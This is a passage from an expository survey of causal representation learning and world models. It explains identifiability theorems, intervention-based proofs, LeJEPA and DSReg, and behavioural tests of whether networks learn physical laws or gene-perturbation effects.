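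Kori and Russo conclude that the target should be the weakest set of equivalences that still preserves the intended prediction, intervention or decision. By that standard, the two-ball model with turned axes is good enough for planning pushes if it has correctly learned that a push on the first ball raises ẑ₁ and lowers ẑ₂ by equal amounts. It has problems when someone sets one coordinate by itself, or when a spring changes one mechanism and the model has to relearn two equations. For the three gauges, a Markov equivalent graph is good enough for forecasting readings, but not for deciding whether to turn X.

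The scheme lists conditions without giving a method for meeting them, and it assumes that the model records or can infer every relevant common cause. Still, it makes claims of identifiability easier to check, because readers are less likely to mistake a proof that the hidden state can be recovered up to linear mixing for a proof that the model can predict the effects of an intervention.

### Whether there is one true set of variables

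All these theorems presuppose true hidden variables for the model to find or miss. With two balls on two rails, nobody will object. A favourite counterexample, which Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed in 2004, is total cholesterol. Doctors long treated it as one cause of heart disease, but it is a sum of different kinds, mainly LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which the example takes to lower it. (Later drug trials have cast doubt on the benefit of raising HDL.)

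Suppose that each extra unit of LDL adds one point to a risk score and each extra unit of HDL removes one. A patient has 130 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, for a total cholesterol of 180. Raising the total to 200 would raise the score by 20 if the increase were all LDL, lower it by 20 if it were all HDL, and leave it unchanged if it were half of each. The effect of raising the total is therefore undefined until someone specifies how LDL and HDL change. Total cholesterol may still predict heart disease well among people whose LDL and HDL vary in the usual way.

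Woodward has argued that variables are better suited to causal analysis when an intervention can set them unambiguously, when setting them has definite effects on other variables, and when they can take their values independently of one another. Total cholesterol fails the first two tests, and it fails the third if the model also includes LDL and HDL. Theories of causal abstraction similarly require that different ways of setting a coarse variable have the same effects.

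As with the two balls, the total and difference of LDL and HDL are, apart from scale, the original axes turned by 45 degrees, and the arithmetic doesn't make either pair more real. If a drug lowers LDL and leaves HDL alone, that is a reason to prefer LDL and HDL as the variables. But suppose the two balls sit on a common carriage, with one crank that moves the carriage and another that changes the gap between the balls. Then the midpoint and the gap can change one at a time, so the turned axes are the right ones. I think this answers the worry about true variables for most practical purposes. Once we specify which changes can occur separately, some sets of variables fit those changes and others do not, so a model can have the wrong variables.

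### Whether identifiability should be the aim

Lange and Kording accept that more passive data cannot remove confounding, but they object to making identifiability the sole target of causal learning. They argue that identifiability proofs aim to recover a "true" model, while people get by with models that are good enough to act on. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, is useful though strictly false. The best variables also change with the goal. Someone planning a route can treat a bicycle as a vehicle, but when the chain breaks, they need to treat it as a set of sprockets. Lange and Kording also distinguish uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about what will happen, since identifiability does not guarantee accurate prediction and is not required for it. Finally, an agent can often avoid the hardest problems of passive data by acting and seeing what happens.

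Much of this is compatible with Kori and Russo's approach. Calling a model good enough for a task means claiming that whatever the data leave undetermined does not affect the task. Identifiability up to an equivalence is a way to state that claim precisely. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that it seems futile to interpret quantities in an unidentifiable model. This matters if people want to interpret a world model as well as use it, since two equally accurate networks could lead them to different explanations of the same machine.

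Lange and Kording also suggest keeping a collection of plausible models and averaging their answers, with error bounds. For the three gauges, weighting the three graphs equally gives an average effect of (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, which is not the effect in any of them. Reporting the range from 0 to 6 would be more honest, but more records would not narrow it, because the graphs fit them equally well. An operator could soon find the effect by turning X by hand a few dozen times and watching W.

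## What data can identify hidden variables and mechanisms

The operator of the three gauges can change X directly because X has its own dial. A robot that sees through a camera has no such dial, so it has to find the hidden variables before it can choose to move one and hold the others still. But hidden variables also change for other reasons, and those changes show up in the images. When a push moves one of two balls, one variable changes in a model with the right variables, while two change in a model with rotated axes. Most of the positive results in this field, called causal representation learning, use that difference to prove that the hidden variables can be identified.

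### A proof with two gauges

A heater warms a room. Let z₁ be the heater's output and z₂ the room's temperature, each measured from its average in suitable units:

z₁ = e₁

z₂ = z₁ + e₂

The noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent and standard normal, and e₂ stands for draughts. An analyst sees neither variable, only two unlabelled gauges:

x₁ = z₁ + z₂

x₂ = z₁ − z₂

The analyst knows that all the relations are linear but not what they are. Two interventions are enough to find out.

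1. From the ordinary records, the analyst estimates the joint distribution of the gauges. The logarithm of its density is a constant minus half of a quadratic expression, which has one squared noise term for each mechanism: Q₀ = z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)². In terms of the gauges, this is x₁²/4 + x₁x₂/2 + 5x₂²/4. There are endless ways to split that into two squares, which is the problem of the turned axes again.
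2. Someone fits a steadier valve that halves the spread of the heater's output. Only the heater's term changes, so Q₁ = 4z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)².
3. The analyst subtracts one expression from the other. The room's term cancels, leaving Q₁ − Q₀ = 3z₁² = ¾(x₁ + x₂)². The difference depends on the gauges only through their sum, so the sum must track the heater.
4. Someone puts the old valve back and opens a window so wide that the outside air sets the room's temperature whatever the heater does (z₂ = e₂). The heater and the room are now independent. Apart from scale, x₁ − x₂ is the only combination of the gauges that is uncorrelated with x₁ + x₂, so it must track the room.
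5. In the ordinary records, x₁ − x₂ rises by one unit on average for each unit of x₁ + x₂. This gives the strength of the heater's effect on the room.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) proved the general version, with d hidden variables, linear equations and a linear observation function that loses no information. An intervention on one variable changes one squared term, so the subtraction leaves at most two squares, the old term and the new one, or a single square if the variable has no causes among the hidden variables. The analyst can therefore tell which interventions acted on variables at the top of the causal graph and work down from there, without knowing the targets in advance. One intervention on each variable is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

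If nobody ever opens the window in the example, a rival model could keep the heater as its first variable and use the draught, e₂, as its second, with no causal link between them. This model fits both the ordinary records and the steady-valve records perfectly, but it has no variable for the room's temperature, and in it the heater affects nothing. Squires and colleagues give a similar pair of models.

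The kind of intervention also matters. Opening the window is a *perfect* (or "hard") intervention, which removes the influence of a variable's causes. A *soft* intervention changes the variable's equation but can leave its causes some influence. If someone had only doubled the heater's effect, so that z₂ = 2z₁ + e₂, then z₁ + z₂ could have been mistaken for the room's temperature. The heater's coefficient would have changed from 2 to 3 for this sum, instead of from 1 to 2 for the true temperature. With soft interventions, the theorem recovers only which variables are upstream of which, not which links are direct.

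### When the observation function is curved

Camera images depend nonlinearly on the hidden variables. Von Kügelgen, Blei, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, don't assume that the observation function or the causal equations are linear. With two hidden variables, observational data plus data from one perfect intervention on each is enough to identify them, barring certain coincidences. With more than two, their proof uses two different perfect interventions on each variable.

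Burak Varıcı and colleagues reached similar counts, according to the survey of earlier work in Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*. Their methods need one hard intervention per hidden variable if the observation function is linear and two, along with ordinary data, if it is not. Recovering only the causal graph may require less data. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, recover it from at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, without assuming how many hidden variables there are.

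Proofs that rely on paired interventions often assume that the analyst knows which two datasets share a target. This is a strong assumption because the variables have not been observed. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that when each intervention acts on a single variable, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from the variables' names.

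### Before-and-after pairs and time series

Johann Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, with everything else about the scene unchanged, so each pair isolates a change. For example, a pair could be two photographs of the two balls, taken before and after one of them is moved. If the data include pairs in which each ball moves alone, they rule out the turned axes, because both coordinates on those axes change even when only one ball moves.

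Squires and colleagues consider unpaired data more realistic in fields such as biology, where measuring a cell's RNA usually destroys the cell. A robot can collect nearly paired data by recording the frames just before and after a push. The more that other things in the scene move between those frames, the less the frames resemble a true pair.

Longer recordings let the learner use the order of events. CITRIS, a method by Phillip Lippe and colleagues (2022), learns from sequences in which something intervenes on the hidden variables from step to step. According to Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, CITRIS assumes that each variable's next value depends only on the current state, by rules that stay the same over time, and that no variable affects another within a single step. It also assumes that the learner receives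 a record of which variable was the target at each step. A robot's action log could serve as that record only if someone already knew which hidden variable each action targets.

Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) relied instead on sparse mechanisms, preferring variables for which each action and each earlier variable influences only a few later variables. In the two-ball example, the spring changes one equation in the true variables and two in the turned ones, so this preference selects the true variables.

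Mechanisms can also change gradually, as when a car enters a bend and the relation between steering, speed and sideways acceleration shifts. *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) treats the mechanism at each moment as a weighted mixture of a few basic ones. The learner first trains on labelled recordings of each basic mechanism alone. It can then recover the hidden variables, up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each, and estimate the changing weights in new recordings, including mixtures absent from training. For d hidden variables, the guarantee covers up to d + 1 basic mechanisms.

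### Environments that nobody designed

Between summer and winter, the weather, the insulation and the residents' habits may all change together, and none of these changes is a perfect intervention, which would cut a variable off from its causes. Ng and colleagues therefore allow soft interventions on several unknown targets at once, and the observation function can be any smooth, invertible function. But they assume that each hidden variable equals a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and that these functions are not linear in every environment.

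Their proof starts at the bottom of the causal graph, with a variable that affects no other hidden variable. This variable appears in the log density only in a squared term with a constant coefficient, so any third derivative taken at least twice with respect to it is zero. When the environments differ enough, these zeros identify the variable, and its statistical neighbours are its direct causes. The procedure then removes it and repeats the search on the remaining variables.

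The result is the complete causal graph, but the variables can come out blended. Suppose that a heater and sunshine both warm a room, and that nothing else depends on the room. The recovered heater and sunshine each stand alone, while the recovered room temperature may be a mixture of all three. In general, a variable may mix with those of its direct causes that also act directly on everything it affects. The demand for variety is also steep. Three variables in a chain need at least 14 environments by the paper's formula, and the paper's simulations use only three hidden variables. (A revised version of the paper withdrew an earlier claim to have improved on a 2023 result by Jin and Syrgkanis, though it still needs less knowledge of the interventions.)

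Linear models need fewer environments. Chen, Liu and Wang prove that having at least as many environments as hidden variables is enough if the noise is not normally distributed, the environments vary enough and the number of hidden variables is known. The recovered variables are still blended with direct causes in the same way.

### Fewer environments than variables

When each intervention targets a single variable, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to the number of variables. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) avoids this by letting each intervention target many variables.

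Suppose six lamps of varying brightness, each with its own pattern, light a wall, and a camera records their combined light. On each of four nights, someone switches off three lamps, so that each lamp is off on a different pair of nights. Only the lamp that is off on nights 1 and 2 shines on both nights 3 and 4, so the pattern common to nights 3 and 4 belongs to that lamp. Comparing the other pairs of nights isolates the other five lamps in the same way. Ten nights would be enough for 252 lamps, because there are 252 ways to choose the five nights when a lamp is off.

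The theorem works in the same way. Each intervention holds its targets at zero, so they disappear from the data, and comparing environments isolates each variable's contribution. The analyst does not need to know the switching schedule, because it can be inferred from how much the environments have in common. The number of environments needed grows as the logarithm of the number of variables, and no method could do better in general, even if every variable were visible. To recover the causal graph as well, the analyst needs ordinary records under two noise conditions that rescale each variable's noise by a different factor.

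Most identifiability theorems assume unlimited data. Lee and colleagues also bound the error for a sample of n observations. The error in the estimated observation function falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. An earlier bound by Acartürk and colleagues, for interventions with single targets, falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times the data. The causal graph is recovered exactly with high probability if its weakest link is strong enough. For a link of given strength, doubling the number of variables requires about four times the data.

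All this still assumes a linear observation function and no measurement noise. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) allows noisy measurements, but its method requires the causal graph and the intervention targets as inputs.

### From recorded environments to new ones

Two models can agree in every recorded environment and still disagree in the next one. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, work out when this can happen. For each environment a, they compare the distribution of the hidden variables c with the one in a baseline environment a₀:

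log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

If two models fit the recorded environments equally well, some translation between their hidden variables preserves all the differences between those environments. The models agree about a new environment exactly when the same translation also preserves how that environment differs from the recorded ones. Suppose the records cover a house with new roof insulation and the same house with sealed windows, but never with both. If the two differences simply add, the records determine what happens in the house with both changes. If the changes may interact, two models can match all the records and still disagree about that house. Recovering the right variables is therefore not enough to answer every what-if question.

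### LeJEPA and the Gaussian world

LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun proposed in 2025, needs neither interventions nor labels. It trains a network, the encoder, to give similar codes to two related views, such as nearby frames of a video. The codes also have to follow a standard normal distribution across the dataset, which prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code.

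Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analysed this method in what they call a Gaussian world. Each of N hidden variables is standard normal and independent of the others. From one view to the next, every variable follows the rule

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh standard normal noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. With ρ = 0.9, a ball keeps nine tenths of its displacement and gets a random kick.

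Because the codes have a fixed variance, making the two codes similar is the same as making them highly correlated. If the code is the ball's position z, the correlation is 0.9. A quadratic code, (z² − 1)/√2, has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic one, (z³ − 3z)/√6, has 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Any other code is a sum of such pieces, known as Hermite polynomials. If a share w₁ of its variance is linear, w₂ quadratic and so on, then

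correlation = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

A code that is half linear and half quadratic scores 0.855. Only a purely linear code reaches 0.9, so training to the optimum removes every nonlinear distortion. Since the codes must also be standard normal, they can differ from the true variables only by a rotation or reflection, h(z) = Qz. The codes then change from view to view by the same rule as the true variables.

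The impossibility theorems for unrelated images do not apply here because LeJEPA trains on pairs of related views. For example, a map could rotate each point in a round cloud about the centre by an angle that grows with the point's distance from the centre. This twists the cloud in a spiral but leaves its distribution unchanged. The twist is therefore undetectable from single images, but it is detectable from pairs because the twisted coordinates are less correlated between views than the original ones.

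Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Among all worlds with independent variables, the same distribution in both views, and additive noise, only the normal distribution guarantees that every optimal code is linear. A linear code is optimal only if the slope of the log density is a straight line, which is true of no other distribution. With other distributions, the optimal code stretches a variable unevenly but keeps its values in order.

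Training never reaches the exact optimum, so a third theorem bounds the damage. If δ is the gap to the best possible alignment and ε measures how far the codes' covariances are from the target, the average squared error is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, D is 0.1 and the error is at most 0.11.

The fourth theorem shows that planning with the learned codes yields the same actions and the same total cost as planning with the true variables, if the costs do not change when the hidden state is rotated. Distance to a goal meets this condition if the encoder also encodes the goal, because rotations preserve distances. A cost for letting the first ball get near the edge does not, because it singles out one axis. The theorem also takes the effects of actions as given, though Klindt and colleagues say that a model still has to learn them.

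In simulations that met the assumptions, linear readouts of the codes explained more than 99.9% of the variance in up to 2,048 hidden variables. In a harder test, on a simulated robot arm with two joints, the figure reached 95% when the joint angles were normally distributed. When a trained controller moved the arm, it reached about 80% for both joints at the most favourable spacing between frames, but was close to zero for one joint at the shortest spacings. The true angles never linearly explained more than 50% of the variance in the codes for the controller's movements, compared with 95% for normally distributed angles.

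The controller's movements broke several assumptions, because the angles were not normally distributed, the joints had limits, and one joint changed more slowly than the other. Unequal speeds matter because a nonlinear feature of a slow variable can change more slowly than a fast variable. If the slow variable has a correlation over time of 0.99 and the fast one 0.95, the square of the slow variable still has a correlation of 0.98. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data by something close to a random walk, which would mean that a robot learns its best world model from movements that don't serve a task.

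A more important limit for mechanisms is that the hidden variables in the Gaussian world never influence one another. LeJEPA can recover the state of such a world and how it drifts, but there is no causal graph to find.

### DSReg and individual variables

A rotation of the learned variables is harmless for some plans but a serious problem for others. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable mixes the two objects' positions, changing it to move the cup may also move the knife.

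Rotating the codes leaves their distribution unchanged, so no statistic of the codes can reveal the rotation. DSReg instead uses which parts of the image depend on each variable. Suppose there are two balls, each on its own rail covering 100 pixels. Each true variable moves one ball and affects 100 pixels, which makes 200 dependencies in total. If a rotation mixes the two variables, each mixed variable moves both balls and affects 200 pixels, so the total rises to 400. DSReg keeps the trained encoder and searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies.

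Under the theorem's three assumptions, this search recovers every individual variable, up to order and sign. First, the encoder must already have found the hidden state up to a rotation, as LeJEPA does in the Gaussian world. Second, no two variables may affect exactly the same set of pixels, though one set may contain another, as when the lighting affects every pixel and a ball affects only some. Third, no fixed combination of the influences on a pixel may cancel. This rules out a linear observation function wherever two variables affect the same pixel, because their influences are constant and some fixed combination of them always cancels.

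The second assumption is demanding because a variable's set includes every pixel that it affects in *any* likely state of the scene. If two balls can move anywhere on the table, each eventually affects all the table's pixels, so their sets are identical and the theorem no longer applies. DSReg may still separate them in practice, because it estimates the dependencies near many sample points and minimises the sum of their absolute sizes, and at any one moment the two balls usually affect different pixels. But the theorem applies to the number of dependencies, not to this sum.

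On encoders trained on rendered images, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels, whereas standard methods that used only the codes left the variables mixed. DSReg also improved results on all six tests of practical use, which included image editing, control and detecting surprising events. Every test used simulated or rendered data, and Zheng and colleagues name a physical robot as the next step.

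*When do neural networks learn world models?* proves that a network biased toward simple functions and trained on enough tasks recovers the hidden variables behind the data, even if each task depends on them in a complicated way. The result is sensitive to the network's architecture.

The main theorems compare as follows.

| Data | Main assumptions | Recovered | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect intervention per variable (Squires and colleagues) | Linear equations and observation function | Variables and graph | Order and scale |
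| Two perfect interventions per variable (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Invertible observation function | Variables and graph | Order and rescaling, possibly curved |
| Labelled regimes in a time series (Fan and colleagues) | Mixtures of basic mechanisms | Variables and changing weights | Order and rescaling, possibly curved |
| Many varied environments (Ng and colleagues) | Additive normal noise, some nonlinear equations | Graph | Blending with some direct causes |
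| About log d environments, several targets each (Lee and colleagues) | Linear equations and observation function | Variables, graph and targets | Order and scale |
| Pairs of nearby views (Klindt and colleagues) | Independent normal variables | Hidden state and its drift | Rotation |
| The same, plus pixel dependencies (Zheng and colleagues) | Distinct sets of pixels, no cancellation | Individual variables | Order and sign |

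### Untestable assumptions and synthetic data

Each theorem relies on an assumption about the hidden variables that the data often cannot confirm. Klindt and colleagues say that whether real hidden variables are normally distributed is "unknowable from observations alone". They argue that useful variables are often sums of many small influences, and that such sums tend towards a normal distribution, but concede that this argument is not evidence.

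Some assumptions have testable consequences. In the linear proof, an intervention on one variable leaves at most two squares after the subtraction. If an analyst with many gauges finds five, either the intervention had more than one target or something else in the model is wrong. Squires and colleagues built a statistical test on such consequences. Failing the test can rule out a model, but passing does not prove the model right, because the test also assumes linearity and a fixed observation function.

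Researchers mostly evaluate their methods on synthetic data that they generate to satisfy their own assumptions. Gamella and colleagues criticised this practice and built a physical alternative, a light tunnel with a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The experimenters set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so they know the true values of all five inputs. An ordinary neural network trained with those values as labels can predict all five from the images, which shows that the images contain the necessary information.

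None of the three methods tested recovered the inputs reliably. The first learns from interventions on single variables and assumes an observation function without noise. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, it scored 0.285 on real images and 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator of the same tunnel. It also averaged 7.6 errors in the causal graph on the real images and 2 on the simulated ones. The likely cause is lamp flicker and camera noise, which the method assumes are absent.

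CITRIS failed on both the real and the simulated data, where its learned variables explained 9% and 12% of the variance of the inputs they were supposed to match. The third method compares different views of the same scene, here the camera's images and the readings from the tunnel's other sensors. It found the colours but not the filter angles on both kinds of data. Because these failures also occurred in a clean simulation, noise in the real tunnel cannot explain them. Gamella and colleagues suspect the training itself but could not rule out the choice of network or the limited sample. If they are right, a theorem about the best possible model is little help here, because training did not find that model.

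The light tunnel was also an easier test in one respect, because a computer chose the inputs according to each method's causal assumptions and only the observation function was real. When the hidden variables are real too, there is usually no ground truth to check the results against. Squires and colleagues applied their method to RNA measurements from single cells, and Klindt and colleagues tested whether annotated features of photographs were easy to read from LeJEPA's codes. The accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.589 for DINO, an older method trained on the same images. This is modest evidence that the codes are useful, but it does not show that they match the variables that produced the photographs.

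*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a dilemma between realism and precise evaluation. It provides realistic simulated scenes with known causes, which makes the images harder but keeps the world artificial. For now, the theorems are better established than the methods, and results from the light tunnel suggest that sensor noise and training deserve as much attention as weakening the theorems' assumptions.

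### Which of the four conditions a theorem can secure

These theorems mainly concern the first condition, separable variables. Perfect interventions can satisfy it, and so can DSReg where its assumptions hold. LeJEPA alone cannot, because a rotation may mix all the variables.

A theorem that also recovers the causal graph and the equations can secure modularity, the second condition. The blending that Ng and colleagues allow need not break modularity. Suppose the model's second variable is z₁ + z₂, heater plus room, instead of the room alone. Replacing the heater's valve still requires changing only the model's first equation, and opening the window requires changing only its second. However, raising the model's first variable while holding its second fixed would lower the room's temperature.

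Data can only partly identify the third condition, organisation. A recovered graph shows which variables influence which, but it only distinguishes variables that vary separately in the data. If the fan and the burner in a furnace always start and stop together, both affect the records in the same way, and no theorem here gives a way to separate them. A causal graph also cannot represent the fact that parts make up a whole.

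None of the theorems guarantees the fourth condition, that the system uses all this in its own answers. Yi and colleagues come closest, by showing when the recorded environments determine the right answer in a new one. But identifiability theorems describe what a perfectly fitted model must contain, and a network could accurately encode the heater and the room yet still answer through a shortcut that bypasses that encoding.

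## Testing a world model by how it behaves

A network that relies on a shortcut goes wrong only where the shortcut and the mechanism give different answers. Machine learning researchers usually test a model by measuring its error on data they set aside before training. These data come from the same source as the training data and leave out the same situations, so they rarely include cases where the shortcut fails. For the same reason, more records of the heated house could not distinguish the true equations from the constant model.

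Intervening does not always distinguish between rules that fit the same records either. For example, the three rules T = O + H, T = 20 and T = 40 − O − H all fit the house's records. If someone takes control of the furnace on a 5-degree day and sets it to 15, all three predict 20 degrees, because the thermostat would also have chosen 15. Only a setting the thermostat would not have chosen distinguishes them.

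A useful behavioural test therefore separates conditions that always occurred together in training, at settings where rival models make different predictions. The tester can change the value of a variable, such as the furnace setting, or change a rule, such as by opening a window that halves the effect of the heating. The tester can also have the model predict a quantity it was not trained to predict, which is especially useful when nobody can intervene on the system, as with planets.

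### From positions to forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

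Kepler's ellipses also predict positions very well. Newton's theory adds a force between star and planet,

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything similar, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it a little further on a new task. The new task was to output the force on each planet. They supplied 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

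They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law its predictions followed. The search found a different law in each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they applied the same search to the predictions of a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

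That comparison is a little unfair because the simple method received the masses directly and the network did not. The force depends on a planet's mass, which its positions do not reveal, since a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. In principle, those values are enough to calculate the other forces without knowing the masses, because only the distance changes within a system. A force of 8 at one distance becomes 2 at twice that distance. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the law they recovered, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

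### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might fail to predict it for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A few examples of a new task always fit several patterns, and a learner has to follow one of them when it extrapolates. If it has learned a certain world model, its extrapolations should fit that model's states.

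Their simplest case is a counter that starts on the first of five squares in a row. A network trains on lists of moves (left, right or stay). The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

1. Label each square 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the square on which it ends.
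3. Record which labels the network gives to other lists.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let φ(x) be the square on which list x ends, and m_D(x) the label that the network gives x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The probe has two measures:

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

R-IB is high if the network treats the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it tells different states apart. Both are needed, because a network that labels everything 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 corresponds to an uninformative model and 1 to a perfect one. These are their results for three of the five kinds of network they tested, on the row of squares and on the board game Othello:

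| Network | Squares, R-IB | Squares, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Before fine-tuning, the moves that these networks rated most likely were always legal on the squares and legal more than 99% of the time in Othello. Part of the explanation is that two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. It seems to have learned mainly the facts about the board it needed to predict moves. This is compatible with the finding that Othello-GPT keeps an internal record of the board, since a network can have such a record without using it to learn something new.

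A planet's state is continuous, so for orbits Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a learner given the true state. After fine-tuning on simple functions of the state, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

They also gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten force values from each of five solar systems. Most predictions of the remaining forces were poor. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have replaced all three, so this small experiment is mostly of historical interest.

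### Why the transformer missed the forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three design choices. The first was tokenisation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word in a vocabulary. Neighbouring bins start training with unrelated codes, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position from its codes had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a network that is unsure where the planet is cannot work out its distance from the star. In a simpler experiment with one coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that

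1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where D is the amount of training data and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality.

Using the coordinates directly avoids the problem, but the network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, direct coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

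Even then the network did not learn forces as long as it received many past positions. A short calculation shows why the number of positions matters. If Δt is the time between observations, M the star's mass and **r** the planet's position relative to the star, Newton's law gives approximately

**r**ᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ᵢ − **r**ᵢ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM **r**ᵢ/|**r**ᵢ|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the star's pull. In a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

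A network that receives only the last two positions has too few points to fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the force or something equivalent. Liu and colleagues read the force from such a network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for a network that received 100 positions. The ellipse's dimensions were easier to read from the network with 100 positions (R² of about 0.998) than from the network with two (about 0.9).

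Both networks predict orbits, but the one given 100 positions does it largely with Kepler's curves, and the one given two does it with Newton's forces. The first also predicted better over long stretches, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise, so choosing by prediction error would have favored it. But if a passing body knocked the planet into a new orbit, the force calculation would be right again as soon as both of its input positions came after the knock. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for a long time.

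The remedy is not fully general, because all of Liu and colleagues' orbits had GM = 1. In Vafa and colleagues' data the star's mass varied tenfold, so two positions would not determine the next one, and a network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the star pulls. Liu and colleagues also found the forces by reading the network's internal activity. It is not known whether the network would use those forces in a new task, as the inductive bias probe requires.

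### Switching off genes

Biologists can test models of cells with real interventions. They use CRISPR techniques to switch off a chosen gene, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. A model has to predict the result for genes, or pairs of genes, that were not switched off in its training data. One such model, scGPT, was first trained on the gene activity of more than 33 million cells, according to *PertReason* (2026).

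Simple baselines make these tests informative. One baseline predicts the average change over all the interventions in the training data, whichever gene is switched off. Another, for pairs of genes, adds the two separate effects. If switching off gene A lowers some activity by 2 units and switching off gene B lowers it by 3, the additive baseline predicts that switching off both lowers it by 5. But if A and B are backups for each other, losing both might lower it by 20. A model would have to represent how the two genes work together to predict that drop, and the additive baseline treats their effects as independent.

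*Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) reports that Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five large cell models and two more specialised models with such baselines. None of the models consistently outperformed the baselines.

A later comparison, *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), shows how a model can seem to do well anyway. All the models it tested approximated the cell's overall gene activity after an intervention, but their predictions of the *change* in activity correlated only modestly with the real change. Overall activity is easy to approximate. If switching off a gene affects 20 of 10,000 measured genes, a model that predicts no change is right about the other 9,980.

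Researchers still disagree about how to score these models. *AmbiModBench* (2026) cites a 2025 paper and a 2026 paper on the subject. Judging by their titles, the first argues that deep-learning models "do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics", and the second that spurious correlation inflates performance. An analysis of another benchmark, the Virtual Cell Challenge, found that for genes absent from training, the dominant signal was the overall size of the response. So a model could get part of its score by predicting how strongly a cell reacts without predicting which genes react.

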